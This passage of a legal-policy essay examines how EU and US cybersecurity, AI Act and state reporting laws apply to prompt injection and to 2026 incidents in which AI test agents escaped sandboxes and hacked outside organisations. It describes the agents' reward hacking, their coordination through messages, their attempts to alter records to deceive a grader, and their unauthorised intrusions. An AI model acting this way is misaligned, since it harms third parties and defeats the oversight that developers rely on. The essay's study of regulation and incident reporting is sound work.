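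Article 15 has a more lasting gap because the Act classifies a system by its purpose. An assistant that answers questions about office mail isn't normally classified as high-risk, even if it can read every confidential file in the company. Article 15, the EU's most explicit rule on adversarial inputs, would therefore cover the CV tool but not Copilot in the situation that made EchoLeak possible. Article 55 might apply to the model inside such an assistant, but it addresses serious harm on a large scale rather than a leak from one company's mailbox.

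A high-risk system that is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies two conditions. It must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The preamble adds that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as adversarial attacks. The maker of the CV tool can therefore use general cybersecurity law to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only if its assessment covers hidden instructions as well as passwords and updates. Makers of recruitment software normally carry out the AI Act assessment themselves.

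### What "known exploitable" means for a flaw in every model

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will prohibit companies from selling products in the EU with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and considers it exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. Every current language model is susceptible to prompt injection, and manufacturers can be expected to know that. Read literally, the Act would therefore prohibit the sale of any email assistant that uses a language model to read messages from strangers.

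Lawmakers probably didn't want this, and the text doesn't require it. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies only "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The compliance website Sorena points out that a product does not have to be free of all vulnerabilities. The reference to practical conditions also makes the whole product relevant, not just the model. A program that summarises public news and can't send anything may contain the same model as an email assistant, but an attacker gains much less by manipulating it.

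A workable interpretation would separate specific attack routes from a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection. EchoLeak became a known exploitable vulnerability when Aim demonstrated it to Microsoft, and a manufacturer should not be able to launch a product with such a route still open. The manufacturer would also have to assess and reduce the risk from the model's general tendency to follow stray instructions.

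The act is hard to apply to companies that know their failure rate but not its cause. Suppose a manufacturer's tests show that 3% of indirect attacks succeed. It can train the model to resist the texts that worked, but the next round of testing will find others. If each text counts as a known vulnerability, the company that tests most thoroughly is responsible for the most vulnerabilities, while a rival that tests little can say it knew of none. If no text counts, a company could sell an agent that attackers can manipulate most of the time and call this an accepted risk. An authority would need an agreed test and a maximum success rate to decide such cases, and the act contains neither. The risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation.

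The reporting duty is easier to apply. If criminals steal a customer's data through a prompt injection, the manufacturer can report which product was attacked and how. The final report is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure" is available, so the manufacturer doesn't have to fix the model first. It could instead block outside images or switch off the tool the attackers used.

### Too much privilege, or a property of the model?

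Supporters of general cybersecurity law can argue that prompt injection is an old security problem in a new form. On this view, EchoLeak was possible because a system that took in material from strangers could also read secrets and send them out, and nobody should have allowed that combination. Reddy and Gujral's analysis supports this view by matching the steps of EchoLeak to existing controls in NIST's catalogue, including least privilege, information flow control and network boundary protection. An assessor who strictly enforced those controls could have prevented the theft without knowing how a language model works. NIS2 already requires access control, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to limit the ways into a product and reduce the impact of incidents.

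This argument is convincing for agents with powerful tools, but it fails for the recruiter's CV tool. That tool only reads a CV and produces a score, so it needs no access to mail, files or the internet. Even if the developer removes every other privilege, the candidate can still manipulate the score, which is all he wants to change. The same is true of a model that assesses insurance claims or summarises complaints for a regulator. Such systems depend on the model's own resistance to injection, or on a person who reads the documents anyway, which loses much of the time saved.

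For these uses, the law has to deal with the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* suggests that a useful test would involve attackers who know the defence and adapt to it, human testers as well as programs, and many attempts. Results should be reported separately for each kind of task, because an average of Opus 4.6's coding and computer-use figures would mislead people buying the model for either use. A general duty to test a product's security allows such tests, but a company could also satisfy an inexperienced inspector by showing a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks.

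The duty to test also needs to fall on the right company. A small firm that sells a CV tool usually rents its model and can't retrain it. The model's developer can test it once for all customers, but doesn't know which tools and data each will connect to it. It would make sense for the developer to test the model and disclose the results, and for the firm to use them to decide what its product may do. The Cyber Resilience Act can cover the firm, but it may not cover a developer that supplies the model only as an outside service.

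Language models may be unsuitable for some uses at any realistic level of resistance to prompt injection. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) examines the use of language models to build security infrastructure and finds that many of the risks conflict with good practice and with legal security duties. Ludvigsen proposes remedies that include protective systems around the model and, in certain situations, not using one. The paper covers more than prompt injection, but its conclusion agrees with David C's advice about risks that an organisation can't tolerate.

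Most of the missing rules would not need a new statute. Both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. European standards bodies could specify an adaptive test and the highest acceptable attack success rate for each kind of use, provided they involve people who know how to attack language models. But lawmakers would have to decide whether some tasks should not go to a language model at all, because that decision weighs the benefit to users against harm to other people.

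## Which law applies when the model itself is the intruder?

Most security law deals with outside attackers, like the candidate who hid a line in his CV to get a job, or with employees who misuse their access. In July 2026, the intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had told them to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this or tampered with them.

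The victim's legal position hardly changes, because a company has to deal with a break-in whoever is behind it. The developer's position is much less clear. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but its test caused it, and lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell any authority what its models had done.

### July 2026, day by day

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models looked for the answers instead of doing the work, and inferred that Hugging Face might store them. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the hacking.

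| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents compromise part of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and attributes it to an autonomous AI agent system, but does not know whose |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and staff begin to stop the test |
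| 20 | The two companies find the same stolen credentials in their investigations, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected access keys and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own internal research systems, but its customer data and products were unaffected.

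OpenAI had earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the test, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On July 5 the company found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. It took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

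A reporting law that takes effect when an outsider suffers harm could not have required a report before July 11. If an authority had heard about the July 5 discovery, it could have asked whether it was safe to resume.

### A security failure or an alignment failure?

OpenAI's report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. The security chapter treats the agents much like a group of skilled hackers. The agents found unknown flaws, shared what they learned and moved from system to system, so OpenAI concludes that a company should never rely on a single barrier. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose and says least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever".

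On the security reading, a better sandbox would have prevented the incident, whatever the models tried to do. An inspector could check the sandbox without knowing how OpenAI trained the models. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, for the Associated Press, that many industry critics blame security lapses at the companies for this and similar incidents.

The alignment chapter deals with why the models tried to leave, which OpenAI attributes to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward for a task without doing it as intended. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they left for one another. The models had also been rewarded for similar shortcuts in training, and over one training run they became more likely to probe off-limits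 systems.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT. In some of these trials, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a hundredfold. An inspector who looked only at the network would have had no reason to ask about those instructions or that software.

Both readings are right about July, but they lead to different duties. A security law can require strong containment, which works even if nobody understands why a model misbehaves. Containment is less useful once a customer needs the model to browse the web and log in to other companies' services. Safety then depends more on the model not misusing that access, and a regulator would have to look at its training and behaviour to judge whether it can be relied on.

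OpenAI's staff had trouble combining the two kinds of knowledge. The people who answered the June alert traced it to the test and saw that agents were leaving messages for one another, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize the significance of those messages. The company is now adding misalignment to its incident plan, with rules on who can pause a test. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Governments could create the same gap if they give security incidents to one authority and misbehaving models to another.

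### Incidents at other developers

Other companies soon found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. On September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

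Irregular, an outside security company, was running the tests at Google and Meta. It said the Meta case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers, and a quick report from the first developer affected could help the others check their own tests.

Victims sometimes learned of an intrusion long after it happened. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on June 18. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public 98 days later and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

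Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, added cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune reported that in one case a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident was unacceptable. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

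### What each law makes reportable

The main reporting laws differ in whom they oblige to report as well as in what counts as an incident:

| | NIS2 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The organisation whose data or services the incident compromises | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The frontier developer |
| What is reportable | A "significant" incident, which causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | A "serious" incident, such as a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires injury or catastrophic harm, but also covers some deception by a model |
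| Who receives the report | The national cybersecurity authority or incident response team | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A state body; in California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| How fast | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | "Without undue delay" | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Position in July 2026 | In force where member states had passed their laws | In force, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | Only California's law was in force |

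The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, so a gap in California's definition will also exist in New York and Illinois from January 2027. New York's shorter deadline will require developers to report sooner, but only the same kinds of incidents.

### The duties of the victim and the developer under NIS2

The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that a victim has the same reporting duties even when there is no human attacker. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, where feasible. Its definition of a breach includes accidental ones, so intent is not required. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires covered companies to report significant incidents whether a person or an AI system caused them.

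Hugging Face is based in the United States, but it hosts models, data and applications for customers around the world, which looks much like cloud computing. If NIS2 covers the company, the incident was significant, and the company became aware of it on Monday, July 13, it would have had to send an early warning by Tuesday and a fuller notification by Thursday, July 16, the day it disclosed the intrusion publicly. The early warning must state whether the company suspects a malicious or unlawful act, but it doesn't have to name the attacker, which Hugging Face could not have done.

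NIS2 might also have applied to OpenAI, because the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, and does not require an outside attacker. OpenAI's products kept working, which suggests the incident was not significant for its own operations. But an incident is also significant if it can cause considerable damage to others, and the agents went on to attack another company. If the directive covered the OpenAI company that ran the research systems, a European authority could reasonably have asked for a report.

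A case like Meta's is harder. If someone sets up a test wrongly and a model goes online and hacks a stranger, the developer's data and services may be intact. Only the victim then has a duty to report under NIS2, and the victim may have no idea whose model attacked it. An authority would still learn of the break-in under general cybersecurity law, but not that a developer's model was responsible.

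### Did OpenAI have to report under the AI Act?

Article 55 fills that gap by requiring the developer to report serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission has published a form for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing. It is unclear how much harm makes an incident serious and whether the duty applies during testing.

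Agent Liability EU, an unofficial compliance guide, lists four kinds of serious harm that the Act recognises: serious damage to life or health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt in July, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure under the Act. Stolen code and the cost of rebuilding servers might count as damage to property. If the agents obtained personal data, the incident might also involve a fundamental rights obligation.

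The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, supports a broader reading. It gives signatories five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights. The drafters evidently thought a breach could be serious even if nobody was injured. But the Code is voluntary and can't change the Act's definition, so a developer that hasn't signed could insist on the narrower list.

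The exemption for testing causes more disagreement. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they are on the market or in service, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) that these provisions leave a structural gap. If the duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, a research model the developer never plans to sell may remain outside them, however dangerous it is.

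Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees and warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it. The European Commission also reads the Act broadly. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act's preamble supports this reading, because it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

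The lifecycle argument works best for a model that the developer later sells, because its training and testing are then early stages in a product's life that a regulator can review afterward. OpenAI's research model had no later launch to connect it to the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

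The exemption in Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions". A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's test met this description once the agents were attacking real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had planned a simulation. Still, it would be odd for a developer to keep a laboratory exemption after its experiment had reached someone else's computers, and a court might interpret the provision with that in mind.

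The July incident is an easier case than the next one may be, because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. One agent running on that model executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, Article 2(8)'s exemption for testing before release would not apply to it. If OpenAI had been testing only the research model, the same break-in could have fallen outside the Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

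Exempting research from most of the Act makes sense, because a developer should not have to complete the documentation for a finished product every time it tries out a prototype. The case for exempting incident reports is weaker, because they take little effort and are due only when something has gone wrong. Developers also tend to switch off safeguards when testing dangerous abilities, so an incident may be more likely then than after release. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for documentation but require an incident report whenever a model enters an outsider's system during a test.

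### Did the California law apply?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the states' shared definition to the July incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, so they did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether each condition was met, and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the incident.

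Public radio station KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That claim seems too broad, because the exclusion concerns tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena also thought OpenAI had not designed the test to produce what happened.

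OpenAI's August report strengthened the evidence of deception. Its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating from the automated grader, and they discussed this openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers, and the attempts it saw did not change the logs that its monitors read. A regulator might still regard misleading OpenAI's grader as deceiving OpenAI.

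Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was far below the deaths or billion-dollar losses described in the law. OpenAI's own assessment supports the opposite view. It called the demonstrated abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", and the law lists an autonomous cyberattack as one route to catastrophe. The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger at the end of August than when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July.

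If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, California's 15-day reporting deadline was August 4, about three weeks before the technical report came out. A company has to investigate whether a model was deceptive before it can know whether the law requires a report, but a main purpose of reporting is to inform the government early. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection to the definition as a whole.

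Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished. The public would have learned little even from a compulsory report, because it goes to the emergency office and, as Arnold and Llerena note, needs little more than a date and a short summary.

### Stolen weights that have injured no one

Under the same definition, California treats unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a San Francisco company's best model but has not yet used them. The company has no duty to report the theft itself, even though nobody can recall the copy. It might have to report months later, if someone uses the model to shut down a hospital and a patient is injured.

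General cybersecurity law handles this case better. Under the Commission's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Secret weights would normally count as trade secrets. If the Paris lab counts as a cloud provider, it would have to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the theft, even if it did not yet know what the thief intended. If it counts as a research organisation instead, the directive's general wording about financial loss and damage to others would apply, probably with the same result.

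Under the AI Act, the answer depends on whether the developer has signed the Code. A signatory has promised an initial report within five days, but a non-signatory could argue that theft alone isn't one of the listed harms. An authority might reply that losing a model worth hundreds of millions of euros is serious harm to property, but the developer would then be reporting mainly its own loss, and the danger to everyone else would not count under the legal test.

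Arnold and Llerena would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even if no harm resulted. The argument for reporting theft is especially strong because a warning is most useful before the thief acts. Other developers could look for the same intruder, and software makers could hurry to fix flaws that the stolen model can find. A company may not know for weeks whether the thief got the whole file, so it should have to report a theft that probably succeeded and provide the details later.

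### From OpenAI's report to the Commission's inquiries

OpenAI reported the July incident to the AI Office, as Herbosch notes. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes this as a serious incident report that the Act may not have required. OpenAI may have wanted to be cautious, or to start well with a regulator that could fine it from August 2.

OpenAI did not do the same for an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Both Euractiv and Soares say the Act requires such a report, although Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how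 serious an incident must be. If a developer leans towards reporting one incident but not another, the authority is left with an incomplete record, even if each decision is defensible.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. On August 29, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first formal requests for information, which covered security against threats, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Huxiu reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 providers. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks.

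Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. Virkkunen described the requests in nearly the same terms as the August requests, so they may not have been a separate round. A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

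A request can still have force, because the Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers. A request would also help settle the argument about testing if a company refused to answer because it considered its model exempt. So far the Commission has shown that it can ask about the incidents, which is easier than proving that Article 55 covered every model involved.

The AI Act's strongest remedies are poorly suited to an unreleased model. The AI Office can restrict a model on the EU market or order a recall, but OpenAI's research model was never on sale, and the company stopped all training and use of it on July 25. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as limits on internet access until the developer has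 fixed the problem. Such limits would also cover the developer's next test.

### Prosecutors, courts and a federal investigator

In the United States, state attorneys general acted under older laws. Fifteen of them asked OpenAI on August 3 to preserve its records of the incident and suggested that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20, and California's followed on September 30. General law let these officials demand documents without showing that a critical safety incident had occurred, when the AI law may not have required even a short report.

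Criminal law is harder to apply. The law firm HSF Kramer examined Britain's Computer Misuse Act, whose basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had neither that intent nor that knowledge. Another section covers recklessness and "causing an act to be done", which could describe using an agent, but the firm doubts it would apply to someone who did not know the agent would touch a third party's computer. If OpenAI ran the same test again after July, it could no longer say such an attack was unforeseeable, though a prosecution would still have to meet the law's precise requirements.

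A claim for compensation looks more straightforward. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to contain a dangerous test and caused the loss, without having to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it. HSF Kramer expects the record of which safeguards were in place, and why, to be central to any dispute. It is less certain that a court would hold a developer automatically responsible for its agent, as it can hold an employer responsible for an employee who breaks the law at work.

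Federal agencies have mainly offered advice. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's work on AI incident response in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. The agencies' ten voluntary practices of October include a category, "SI control incident", that fits the July attack much better than data breach or serious injury does. A legislature could require such incidents to be reported without having to decide whether a model was deceptive.

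Such a duty would need a limit, because an authority could not usefully read a separate report on every misalignment incident. Dempsey cites an account that puts the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. One workable rule would require a report when a model enters, without permission, a system that its developer does not control. This would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and on the companies that Gemini hacked, but not an agent that only read public census data. Developers could summarise near misses, such as the compromise OpenAI discovered on July 5, in the periodic confidential reports that Arnold and Llerena recommend.

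Someone would also have to investigate the worst cases. METR and Redwood Research examined the July incident, but at OpenAI's invitation. After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. A federal investigative body for AI incidents could work the same way if it had staff who understood both networks and model training. Arnold and Llerena also want authorities to have investigative powers, because officials often won't know which details they need until after an incident.

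### Two reports about one break-in

An authority that received reports from both companies might have connected their evidence before the companies did on July 20. OpenAI had found credentials that its agents had taken, and Hugging Face recognised them as ones it had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI system. Making the connection sooner would have mattered more if the agents had still been inside Hugging Face.

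Under current EU law, a victim covered by NIS2 reports to a national authority or response team, while a developer reports to the AI Office in Brussels. The single entry point the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus does not cover developers' reports under Article 55 of the AI Act, and the member states' preference for national entry points would leave a French victim's report in Paris. Adding Article 55 to the common channel, and requiring the authorities to share what they receive, would let an official compare a victim's report of an unidentified attacker with a developer's report of a missing agent.
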